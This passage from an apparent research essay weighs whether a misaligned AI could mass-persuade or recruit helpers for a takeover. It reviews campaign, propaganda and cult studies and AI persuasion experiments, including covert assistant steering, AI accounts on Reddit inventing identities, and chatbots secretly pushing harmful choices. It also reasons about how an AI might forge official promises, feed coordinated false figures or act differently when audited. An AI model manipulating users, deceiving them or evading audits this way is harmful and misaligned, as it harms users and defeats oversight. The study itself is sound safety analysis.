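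Mercier's theory is less reassuring about chatbots than about television. He thinks people ignore most mass media partly because they can't argue back, but change their minds when colleagues, friends or relatives give them good arguments. A chatbot reaches as many people as a television channel and can also answer their objections. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, which argues that Mercier underestimates selfish manipulation, quotes him as saying that overcoming people's resistance takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments". An assistant that had given someone good advice about their taxes and health for two years could offer all of these.

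People may also be less vigilant with machines. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, people said there was little point in trying to change an AI's mind because it has no real opinions or has fixed ones. However, the best time to exercise is another subject on which being wrong has almost no consequences.

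### What campaigns achieve

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) provides the best evidence for minimal effects. It combines 40 existing field experiments on American campaigns with nine new studies of door-to-door canvassing. In most of the new studies, a canvassing organisation recruited voters to an online survey on many subjects. Canvassers then visited them and either argued for a candidate or had an unrelated conversation, and the organisation surveyed the voters again. The table gives the averages for the existing experiments.

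| Type of contact | Average shift (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Party primary | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 points means a campaign wins over about one voter in 800. The new studies also found an average effect of about zero close to a general election. The same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 mayoral primary, so incompetent canvassing doesn't explain the result. In Ohio in 2016, its canvassing shifted voters in a Senate race in late August. That shift had vanished by election day, and further canvassing in the autumn had no detectable effect.

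Kalla and Broockman argue that this is because, late in a general election, voters have already heard the arguments they care about and the party label settles most of their choices. Primaries and many ballot measures lack that label, so campaigns have more influence. The experiments count against an older explanation, that rival campaigns cancel each other out, because canvassers visited voters chosen at random and opponents could not have aimed their replies only at those voters.

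Advertising does little better. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 presidential campaign advertisements on 34,000 Americans over 29 weeks in 2016, using a car insurance advertisement for comparison. On average, a campaign advertisement shifted opinion of a candidate by 0.05 on a five-point scale, and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The effects were small for both Democrats and Republicans, for both attacks and praise, and in both closely fought and safe states. These were survey experiments, so the small effects were not due to people failing to watch the advertisements. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) later ran a field experiment with online advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times, and again found only a small effect on vote share.

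Better wording might not help much either. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021) reviewed research on how to write persuasive messages. The typical correlation between a design choice and persuasiveness was 0.10, so the choice accounts for about 1% of the variation.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russia's 2016 online campaign and changes in people's attitudes or votes, even though the campaign's accounts posed as Americans. They matched repeated surveys of 1,496 Twitter users to the posts in those users' feeds. They estimated that the campaign could have reached 32 million American users, but 1% of the surveyed users accounted for 70% of the exposures. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to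 vote for Trump, saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did. In the last month before the election, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

This study wasn't an experiment, so it can't show that the posts had no effect. It also doesn't cover other platforms or the hacking of political opponents. Eady and colleagues add that a foreign campaign may succeed by provoking a reaction in the target country to the interference itself.

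### Why isn't AI persuasion more visible?

Tadepalli extends the sceptical argument to AI. He reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, its effects should be easy to see. In the 2026 midterms, American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, published in 2024. None of the five operations in it scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) similarly concludes that traditional sources of influence overshadowed AI in the 2024 elections.

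Some of this evidence is weak. Even someone who fears AI persuasion would expect an advertisement made with AI to have little effect, because it is still an advertisement. Polls can be wrong for many reasons. The 2024 operations used much weaker models than today's, and OpenAI can report only the operations it catches.

Tadepalli's figures on chatbots that canvass by text message are stronger evidence, although they come from one campaign. Only 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At that reply rate, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies. Even if the chatbot shifted each person who replied by 10 points, about the average in the large British experiments of 2025, the average shift across all 100,000 would be 0.17 points.

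Simon has this bottleneck in mind when he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Generating an AI's words costs almost nothing, so most of that money presumably goes towards getting people's attention. A more persuasive AI would still lower the cost per persuaded voter, because it would change the minds of more of the people it reached, but it couldn't persuade people who never reply.

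Low reply rates are good evidence that an AI would struggle to win over strangers by text message, but they show little about how well an assistant could persuade people who already consult it every day.

Linch rates current AI below an ordinary professional persuader because of the lack of visible effects, though laboratory experiments alone would put it at or above that level. Linch is moderately uncertain about this, and thinks researchers understand AI's persuasive ability much less well than its ability at mathematics or hacking.

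### The Reddit experiment

One experiment outside the laboratory is harder for sceptics to explain. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the accounts' comments. For each comment, the system wrote 16 candidate replies and an AI judge chose one. Some versions of the system also guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

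Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Linch reports that the AI accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users by that measure. In a similar test by OpenAI, where paid contractors rated the arguments, GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile. The Zurich researchers withdrew their paper after a public outcry, and Reddit's chief legal officer called their conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

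Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed an invented identity, such as a profession or a personal history, and 65% appealed to personal experience. This could defeat the part of vigilance that checks the source. A human can also lie about who they are, but an AI can claim to be a nurse to one reader and a veteran to the next, and keep up thousands of such stories at once.

Nobody has shown, however, that the false identities caused the high scores. Jaidka and Ahmed studied the wording of the comments, not which ones won deltas, and the best of 16 drafts might have done well without the lies. The forum is also one of the most favourable places for persuasion, because its users ask strangers to change their minds. So the experiment shows that AI can persuade people who don't know they are in a study, but the AI didn't have to win their attention first.

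### What small averages can hide

The campaign experiments measured average effects, but a takeover might need only a few committed helpers. Suppose an advertisement turned one viewer in 1,000 into a devoted follower and did nothing to the rest. If a billion people saw it, it would create a million followers, but support would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck would have missed a rise that small, because their estimate for voting intentions had a margin of error of about 1.4 points. They also compared large groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, but those comparisons can't reveal rare individuals scattered across every group.

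Some groups of voters respond more than the average. In a summary of their work, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that the canvassing organisation ran early experiments to find persuadable voters and then concentrated on them. In one state, this won an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race, compared with choosing voters from polling and intuition. The organisation needed large experiments to find these voters, but an AI in conversation with millions of people could learn much the same thing from its ordinary work. The text-message figures also point to a small responsive group, since 170 to 340 of every 100,000 people contacted would have talked to an uninvited political chatbot for an hour.

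But voting is private and requires almost no sacrifice. Hidden groups of persuadable voters make hidden groups of potential accomplices more plausible, but don't show that they exist.

### Does the limit lie in the persuader or the listener?

Kokotajlo thinks persuasion has a lot of "room for growth", because some strategies may work only in a precise form, for a particular kind of person, and no human has enough conversations to find that form. Research on messages supports part of this. The review of message design found that the same choice had very different effects in different cases. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed a large archive of campaigns' own advertising tests and found small but meaningful differences in how persuasive the advertisements were, which common theories did little to predict. A persuader that could test everything would have an edge over one working from theory,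 but the edge might be modest, since tailoring arguments to individuals has so far added very little to AI's persuasive effect.

Studies that find no effect from human campaigns are stronger evidence that AI persuasion would be weak if the limit is the listener rather than the persuader. A better canvasser would add little if voters ignore canvassers because they have already heard everything that matters to them, but AI could do much better if they ignore canvassers who know few facts and give everyone the same script. AI has outperformed champion debaters, which suggests that some of the limit is the persuader's skill. However, its effect nearly disappeared within a year, which suggests that much of the limit is the listener, who goes back to the same friends, news and habits.

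A powerful AI might be able to change those surroundings too. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that such an AI could influence a person's allies and social media as well as the person, and so shape nearly everything that person sees. This would remove the competing messages that Kalla and Broockman blame for the failure of campaigns. I find this the most convincing reply to the sceptics in principle, but also the least relevant to the early stages of a takeover, because an AI with that much control over what people see would already be very powerful.

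### What would change the argument

An experiment like Kalla and Broockman's, with AI in place of the canvassers, would be a good test of mass persuasion. If the AI moved votes by several points close to a contested general election, among people who weren't paid to listen, the sceptics would be wrong. Those who fear mass persuasion would be wrong if much more capable models kept persuading people better than humans do in the laboratory but did no better than human canvassers in such experiments.

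A few committed helpers are much harder to rule out. Researchers would have to count the people who made a personal sacrifice for an AI after months of contact, such as giving up a week's pay or keeping a secret from their family. If they followed 30,000 people and none did, the true rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, the share of willing users assumed in the earlier example.

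## Can everyday AI assistants shift beliefs unnoticed?

An everyday assistant's users come to it, so it doesn't have to find an audience, which is where most campaigns fail. It could also influence them without arguing openly. In the best test so far, an assistant that slipped arguments into ordinary conversations barely changed its users' views. Slanted assistants have had larger effects in experiments where people could not avoid the subject.

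### How an assistant can tilt its users

An assistant can shift its users' views by choosing which facts to include. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people viewed mock search results pages, some with an AI summary that favored one side of a public issue. People who saw a summary ended up closer to its position in their attitudes, intended actions and policy support.

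The slant needn't be deliberate. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared news articles with AI browsers' summaries of them. The summaries were less politically biased than the articles, but the browsers toned down pro-Republican stances more often than anti-Republican ones. So even if each summary were fairer than its article, someone who read only summaries would still get a lopsided picture of the news.

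An assistant can also finish people's sentences with an opinion, recommend one product and say little about its rivals, or leave out an option entirely. Omissions are probably the hardest to spot, since users would already have to know what was missing.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion in conditions close to ordinary use. The researchers built their own assistant, with web search, voice and other standard features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already used another assistant could transfer their preferences. After four weeks, when users had grown used to the assistant and trusted it slightly more, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

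For 1,422 people, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. It was told to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, for a sentence or two, and at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it fits easily into conversations about jobs, money and AI.

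| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for paying $1,500 a month (points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The covert effect is so small that its margin of error just reaches zero, and the 1-point shift could easily be chance.

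One reason is that the topic rarely came up. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to every user's daily digest and suggested questions about the economy to the home page, but by the end only 60% of the group had encountered the topic, and the assistant had raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

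Rarity can't fully explain the small effect. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of hearing the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the entire effect came from the people who heard it, their average shift would be 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users whose earlier chats had offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but did not shift any more than they did.

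However, people in the covert group averaged only about two conversations that mentioned basic income, so in eight weeks they read perhaps 120 words about it, roughly half as many as in the one open conversation. The experiment is good evidence that passing remarks do little, but much weaker evidence about what an assistant could do by returning to a subject every day.

### Getting caught

Even with so few remarks, the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and said they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't send measurably fewer messages during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week.

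Cruder steering gets caught quickly. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions for a few hours. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt, the standing instructions that shape its replies. SpaceDaily reported that the company promised to publish these prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had given the same explanation for an incident that February. Two months after the South Africa episode, PolitiFact reported that xAI had temporarily taken Grok offline because it was praising Hitler.

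Grok was unusually easy to catch because it replied in public, where thousands of people could compare its answers. A private assistant that made the same remarks to one user in a thousand might go undetected for much longer. The known cases are also a selected sample, because they include only steering that somebody noticed.

Still, an assistant that wants more influence than the one in the eight-week experiment has to raise its subject more often or argue harder, and either makes its influence easier to notice. A user who loses trust in the assistant is also harder to persuade. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk people out of economic misconceptions and found that it was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

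### When the subject is certain to come up

Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a side test in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. Some got an assistant told to argue that social media is good for mental health, avoid volunteering any harms, and steer web searches towards favourable evidence. The rest got a balanced account. The slanted assistant moved people's attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the covert assistant's effect on attitudes to basic income. The change was mainly in beliefs about harms, which the slanted assistant had left out. The effect on attitudes shrank to 0.10 standard deviations after three weeks and was no longer detectable after nine.

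Writing assistants have similar effects. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to favour one side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Even when the suggestions contradicted people's own opinions, only 30% noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced.

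A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, covered 2,582 people and more serious questions, such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of its suggestions. The open conversation on basic income moved people about as far, although the questions differed. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce its effect.

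The suggestions also had more influence than the same material shown as fixed text, so something about the act of writing seems to matter. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible explanation but does not test it causally. Suggestions appear just as a writer is deciding what to say next, so they influence which ideas the writer develops, much as newspapers influence which issues the public thinks about.

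Recommendations can have an even stronger effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. Clear "Sponsored" labels and a warning lowered this only to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its promotion, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and only about 15% reported noticing any bias.

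Praise for the sponsored books mattered less than how the chatbot described the other books. People were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. Salvi and colleagues compare this to "selective neglect". The chatbot chose its own tactics in each conversation, so these tactics may not have caused the difference in people's choices.

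*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI assistant could get people to choose something bad for them. The 233 participants considered imaginary situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or falling out with a close friend, and rated four options, one sensible and three harmful, before and after talking to GPT-4o. When the assistant had a hidden aim of promoting a particular harmful option, people switched to a harmful one in about 61% of the financial cases and 42% of the emotional ones. With a neutral assistant, they did so in 28% or 36% of the financial cases (the paper gives conflicting figures) and about 13% of the emotional ones. Giving the assistant a list of proven psychological tactics as well as the hidden aim made people no more likely to switch.

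As in the political experiments, these participants had little to lose. Roughly two thirds of the people in the book experiment gave up their chosen book for a dollar. The fitness trackers in the other experiment were fictional and had no brand names, so participants couldn't draw on anything they already knew. Both experiments show that an assistant can easily settle a question when its user has no strong preference and no other source of information, as is the case for many everyday decisions.

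### What the small effect leaves open

Most people who use an assistant will use it for years rather than eight weeks. Whether small nudges would then add up depends mainly on how fast they fade. Suppose an assistant's passing remarks shift a view by 0.02 standard deviations a month, and 40% of the accumulated shift survives to the next month, roughly the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found for open persuasion. The total would level off at about 0.03 standard deviations. If nothing faded, it would reach 1.2 after five years, an enormous change. Velez and colleagues saw no sign in their weekly surveys that the effect was growing. They had planned another survey four weeks later to measure how long the effect lasted, but dropped it because the effect was so small.

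Repetition might also change habits of judgement rather than opinions. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time, and their own judgements became more biased. Judging faces at a glance is very different from forming political views, so this is only weak evidence of what long use might do.

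An assistant that waits to mention one policy will also have far fewer chances to do so than one that slants its answers on whatever comes up. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that politics, policy or social issues came up in about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. A general slant could be slight in each answer and still reach a user many times a year. The researchers point out that a general slant would also alter many more replies, giving outside auditors more chances to find it. Audits offer weaker protection against a misaligned AI, which might behave differently when it suspected a test.

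Users sometimes ask an assistant directly for advice on how to vote, though only in about one in 10,000 of those conversations with Claude. A person who asks for a recommendation expects the assistant to take a side, so the effects of slanted answers and open argument are a better guide to these cases than the 0.034 from the eight-week experiment. The same applies when an official asks an AI adviser which of two policies to choose.

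Finally, assistants increasingly act for people as well as talk to them. Salvi and colleagues cite an estimate that 23% of American consumers made a purchase with AI help in December 2025. An assistant that places orders, answers emails or decides which messages its user sees can affect what happens without changing anyone's mind, as long as the user doesn't check what it does. None of these experiments measured how often people check, or how large a decision has to be before they do.

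## What did propaganda achieve in dictatorships and genocides?

The experiments that found minimal effects took place in democracies, where voters hear rival messages and mostly ignore them. Much of the fear of mass persuasion comes from Nazi Germany and Rwanda, where propaganda seems to have led ordinary people to support or commit atrocities. Researchers have tested this by comparing places the propaganda reached with similar places it didn't. They found effects, though smaller ones than popular accounts suggest. The effects were largest where the propagandists had government backing or an audience that already partly agreed with them.

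### Hate radio in Rwanda

In April 1994 someone shot down the plane carrying Rwanda's president. Extremists from the Hutu majority seized the government, and by late July soldiers, militias and civilians had killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Most Rwandans got their news only from the radio. Allies of the extremists had founded the most popular station, RTLM, in 1993. It called Tutsis cockroaches and urged Hutus to exterminate them.

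In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) tested whether RTLM's broadcasts increased killing. More killing near the transmitters would be weak evidence of this, because the station's founders may have put them where they expected a sympathetic audience. He therefore used mapping software to predict how much of each of 1,065 villages could receive the signal, then compared villages within the same small district, adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception depended mostly on whether a hilltop stood in the way, which should have nothing to do with how violent a village already was.

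He measured participation by counting the people local courts later prosecuted. A village with full coverage had 62 to 69% more such people than a village with none. Few villages had good coverage, so the national effect was smaller. He estimates that RTLM caused about 51,000 people to take part, or 10% of everyone prosecuted. The station accounted for 29% of participation in militia violence but only 6.5% of participation by civilians outside the militias.

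RTLM's effect on the militias was mostly indirect. It brought roughly 22,000 people into militia violence, about 6,000 of them because their own village could receive the broadcasts and 16,000 because other villages within ten kilometres could. Yanagizawa-Drott thinks the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then recruited in the villages around them.

Two checks support his result. First, reception of Radio Rwanda, the state station, which broadcast much less extreme material, had no detectable effect on violence. Second, he used a later survey of about 2,400 households, which doesn't depend on what the courts did. Mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more of their children, but only if the family had lived there during the genocide.

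### How much of it was the radio?

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of his 2007 article, Straus argues that RTLM mattered much less in the genocide than most people think. He interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators, chosen at random in 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered the question said that radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as their main reason. Most had joined after an official or a group of violent men approached them in person, often at home, at a market or in a bar. The timing also suggests a smaller role for radio, since most of the killing happened in April but the surviving recordings are most virulent from mid-May onwards. Straus concludes that radio had a "marginal but real" impact.

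His interviews fit Yanagizawa-Drott's estimates better than they seem to. A man whom a militia leader recruited in a bar could truthfully say that radio hadn't persuaded him, even if the leader was acting on a broadcast. Straus also found that the perpetrators who blamed radio were more likely to have led the killing. This suggests that the station influenced the recruiters more than the recruits, although the most violent men may simply have liked listening to it.

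The two researchers also disagree about how far the signal reached. Straus cites a technician who told the UN tribunal that RTLM had a 100-watt transmitter in the capital and a weaker one on Mount Muhe, in the west. Yanagizawa-Drott uses data from the government's broadcasting agency, which lists the mountain transmitter at 1,000 watts. If the technician was right, much of Yanagizawa-Drott's coverage map is wrong. Random errors in the map would normally make the effect of the broadcasts look smaller than it was, but errors that happened to follow the pattern of violence could make an effect appear where there was none.

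Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, doubts that radio reception is a good measure of listening. People in the region often carried radios to work in the fields, and many Rwandan fields lie on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. Danning, who worked for a free-speech organisation, also tested how well Yanagizawa-Drott's model could pick which of two villages had more perpetrators. It was right 64.4% of the time with radio coverage included and 64.5% without it.

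That test is less damaging than it looks, because in half the villages no more than about a tenth of the area had a signal, so coverage could not have helped much in ranking them. And if people without reception heard the broadcasts anyway, comparing villages would understate the station's influence. It is more worrying that only 104 of the 1,065 villages had a signal across at least half their area, so the evidence on the effects of good reception comes from few places. Danning also cites a 2017 study by Nyseth Brehm that used larger districts and found no significant link between coverage and killing.

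RTLM probably increased the violence, mainly through the militias, but the 10% figure is much less certain. Even if it is right, about nine in ten participants would have taken part without the station. Straus attributes the genocide mainly to a civil war that resumed after the president's death, a state that could mobilise people in every village, and a long history of dividing people by ethnicity. The new government also had thousands of its Hutu opponents killed and let participants keep what they looted. RTLM made all this clear to its listeners, so someone who joined in after hearing it may have been responding to accurate information about what the people in power wanted and what they would do to anyone who refused.

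### Radio and speeches in Germany

German radio provides an unusually good test of propaganda's effects because its political content changed sharply twice. It carried almost no politics until 1929, when the government began broadcasting pro-government political news and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took over the stations, and he spoke on the radio 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

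*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares election results in areas with stronger and weaker radio signals. In 1928, when radio was apolitical, reception made no difference to the Nazi vote. In 1930 the Nazis gained less support where reception was good, and in March 1933 they gained more there. The researchers estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%.

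Much of Germany is too flat for hills to create random gaps in reception, so this study needs more assumptions than the Rwandan one. The reversal partly makes up for this, because if people near transmitters had simply been more inclined to vote Nazi, they would have favored the Nazis in 1930 as well. The March election was also far from free, because the Nazis had arrested Communist leaders and attacked their opponents' meetings. But they did this in places with and without good reception, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

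An effect of 2.9 points in five weeks is large by the standards of American general elections, but it was only about a quarter of the Nazis' gain between November 1932 and March 1933. They had already won 37.3% of the vote in July 1932 with hardly any access to radio.

Hitler's speeches seem to have won few extra votes. In *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, Selb and Munzert (2018) traced 455 public appearances he made between March 1927 and March 1933, attended by at least 4.5 million people in total. Hitler tended to visit populous places, and by 1932 places near an airfield. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely he was to visit each county, paired each county he visited with one he was equally likely to visit but didn't, and compared the changes in the Nazi vote. The difference was negligible in every election except the presidential runoff of April 1932,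 which followed a short, intense and very one-sided campaign. In a Hertie School press release, they judged his speaking ability less important than the economic and political conditions of the time.

The study shows that Hitler's speeches did little for his party's vote in the places he gave them, but its method can only detect local effects. If newspapers carried a speech across the country, or if it inspired party workers who then campaigned elsewhere, the vote could have risen equally in both places in a pair, and the comparison would miss the effect. So the study doesn't prove that Germany would have voted the same way without Hitler.

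Growing up under the regime had a much stronger effect. *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) analysed surveys from 1996 and 2006 and found that committed antisemites were two to three times as common among Germans who had grown up under the Nazis as in the population as a whole. The beliefs had lasted for half a century after the regime fell, whereas most of the shift caused by a persuasive chatbot disappears within a year. Comparing generations can't show whether the cause was school, the Hitler Youth, the radio or the war, since the same children experienced all of them.

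### Why it worked in some places and failed in others

The effect of propaganda depended greatly on what the audience already believed. Once in power, the Nazis used radio to spread antisemitism. Adena and colleagues measured its effects through antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper and through deportations of Jews before 1942, which often began when a neighbour denounced someone. Propaganda had the strongest effect in towns with a long history of antisemitism, such as those where people had massacred Jews during the Black Death, six centuries earlier. In towns that had a Jewish community at that time but no massacre, better radio reception led to fewer letters and deportations. Voigtländer and Voth similarly found that antisemitism rose most in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914.

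Other sources of information mattered too. RTLM's effect was about half as strong in districts where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was six percentage points higher. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that educated people could read the independent newspapers, most of which were less extreme. By the summer of 1933, the Nazis had removed this protection in Germany by closing every independent newspaper and banning all other parties.

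### How a broadcast can coordinate people

Propaganda can also change what people do without changing what they want, by telling them what others will do. Yanagizawa-Drott (2012) built a model of violence around this idea in an earlier version of *Propaganda and Conflict*. The idea goes back to the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on crowds in the 1970s.

Suppose a garrison has 100 soldiers. Ten will mutiny whatever happens, and 40 never will. The other 50 dislike the government but are afraid, and will join only if they expect the mutiny to have at least 40 people. At first they expect only ten, so they stay in their barracks. Then a radio station announces that half the garrison has mutinied. Any of the 50 who hear this believe it and come out, but they give up if they find fewer than 40 people there.

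| How many of the 50 hear the broadcast | Mutineers at first | Mutineers in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 29 | 39 | 10 |
| 30 | 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 60 | 60 |

The mutiny collapses if only 29 soldiers hear the broadcast. If 30 hear it, the mutiny holds, and the 20 soldiers who didn't hear the broadcast see the mutiny and join, so one extra listener adds 50 mutineers. If all 50 hear the broadcast, more than half the garrison rises, which makes the false announcement true.

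A believable promise that nobody will be punished can have the same effect without a lie. If it makes the 50 willing to join a mutiny of only ten, the ten who were going to act anyway are enough to get all 50 to join. RTLM made such a promise on the government's behalf when it let listeners know that nobody would hold them accountable for killing Tutsis.

Some of the Rwandan evidence fits this explanation. Militia violence hardly rose with radio coverage where coverage was low, but rose sharply where most of a village could hear the station, although the margins of error are wide. Yanagizawa-Drott can't tell how much of the effect was coordination and how much was persuasion. In Germany, at least some of the effect of propaganda must have been persuasion, because a signal that the authorities will tolerate denunciations wouldn't give anyone a reason to denounce fewer people.

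### What an AI would have and what it would lack

An AI would be much better than a radio station at finding a receptive audience. The Nazis had to send the same broadcast to the towns it persuaded and the towns it repelled. An AI that talks to people one at a time could learn who is already inclined to agree with it and say nothing unusual to the rest.

The audiences in Germany and Rwanda were receptive to hatred of a minority, a hatred that people had taught one another for generations. There is no comparable tradition of wanting to hand power to an AI. An AI could still inflame an existing hatred to help a human faction, but it would then depend on that faction to give it something in return.

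It would also be hard for an AI to become its users' only source of information. A popular assistant reaches more people than RTLM did, since only about a third of Rwandan households owned a radio, but its users can also read the news, ask another company's assistant or talk to a friend. Children might be more exposed if they learned from the same AI tutor for years. In Nazi Germany, though, schools and youth groups taught the same doctrine, and it was dangerous for parents to contradict it.

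The greatest difference between RTLM and a misaligned AI is authority. People had good reason to believe RTLM about who would go unpunished, because it spoke for a government with an army. An AI has no police or courts, so people would have little reason to believe its own promise of protection. It would have to get an official to make the promise, or forge one from an official. A forged broadcast might work for a few hours before anyone corrected it, which can be long enough for a coup to succeed.

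Private conversation is also a poor way to coordinate people. A soldier who hears a public broadcast knows that the others probably heard it too. If a chatbot tells him that half the garrison has joined, he has only its word, and he doesn't know what it told anyone else. An AI could give all 50 frightened soldiers the same false figure, but the plan might fail if any of them compared what they had been told or warned an officer.

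An AI would also lack the militia leaders who went from village to village. Their influence appears to have stopped at about ten kilometres, which suggests it depended on turning up in person. An AI could contact far more people, but a phone message is easier to refuse than armed men at the door. It would need human followers willing to apply that kind of pressure.

Finally, outsiders could have silenced RTLM. The commander of the UN peacekeepers asked for someone to jam its signal. The US Department of Defense estimated that this would cost about $4 million. American officials decided against it. Opponents of jamming had argued that it would violate Rwanda's sovereignty and the right to free speech. A government that wanted to shut down a widely used AI system would probably face similar objections, along with complaints from people who relied on it.

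## How do cults win and keep followers?

An AI that needed people to act for it in person, as the militia leaders did for RTLM, might try to build a high-demand group. Such a group, often called a cult, asks for great commitment and controls much of its members' lives. Sociologists who observed these groups found that people usually join through friendships, that recruiters fail with most of the people they approach, and that many recruits soon leave.

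### Friends first, beliefs later

In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), Lofland and Stark studied a small group on the American West Coast that expected God to restore the world to the state of Eden by 1967. They disguised its name, but Breschel identifies it in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* as the Unification Church, whose members later became known as Moonies. Its missionary won only five committed converts in her first two years. Lofland and Stark concluded that a person had to meet seven conditions to become fully committed.

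| Condition | What it looked like among the converts |
|---|---|
| Lasting tension | A would-be inventor had failed at college twice |
| A religious view of problems | They knew little about psychiatric or political explanations |
| Seeking | They had tried several churches or occult groups and found them lacking |
| A turning point | They had just moved, lost a job or left education |
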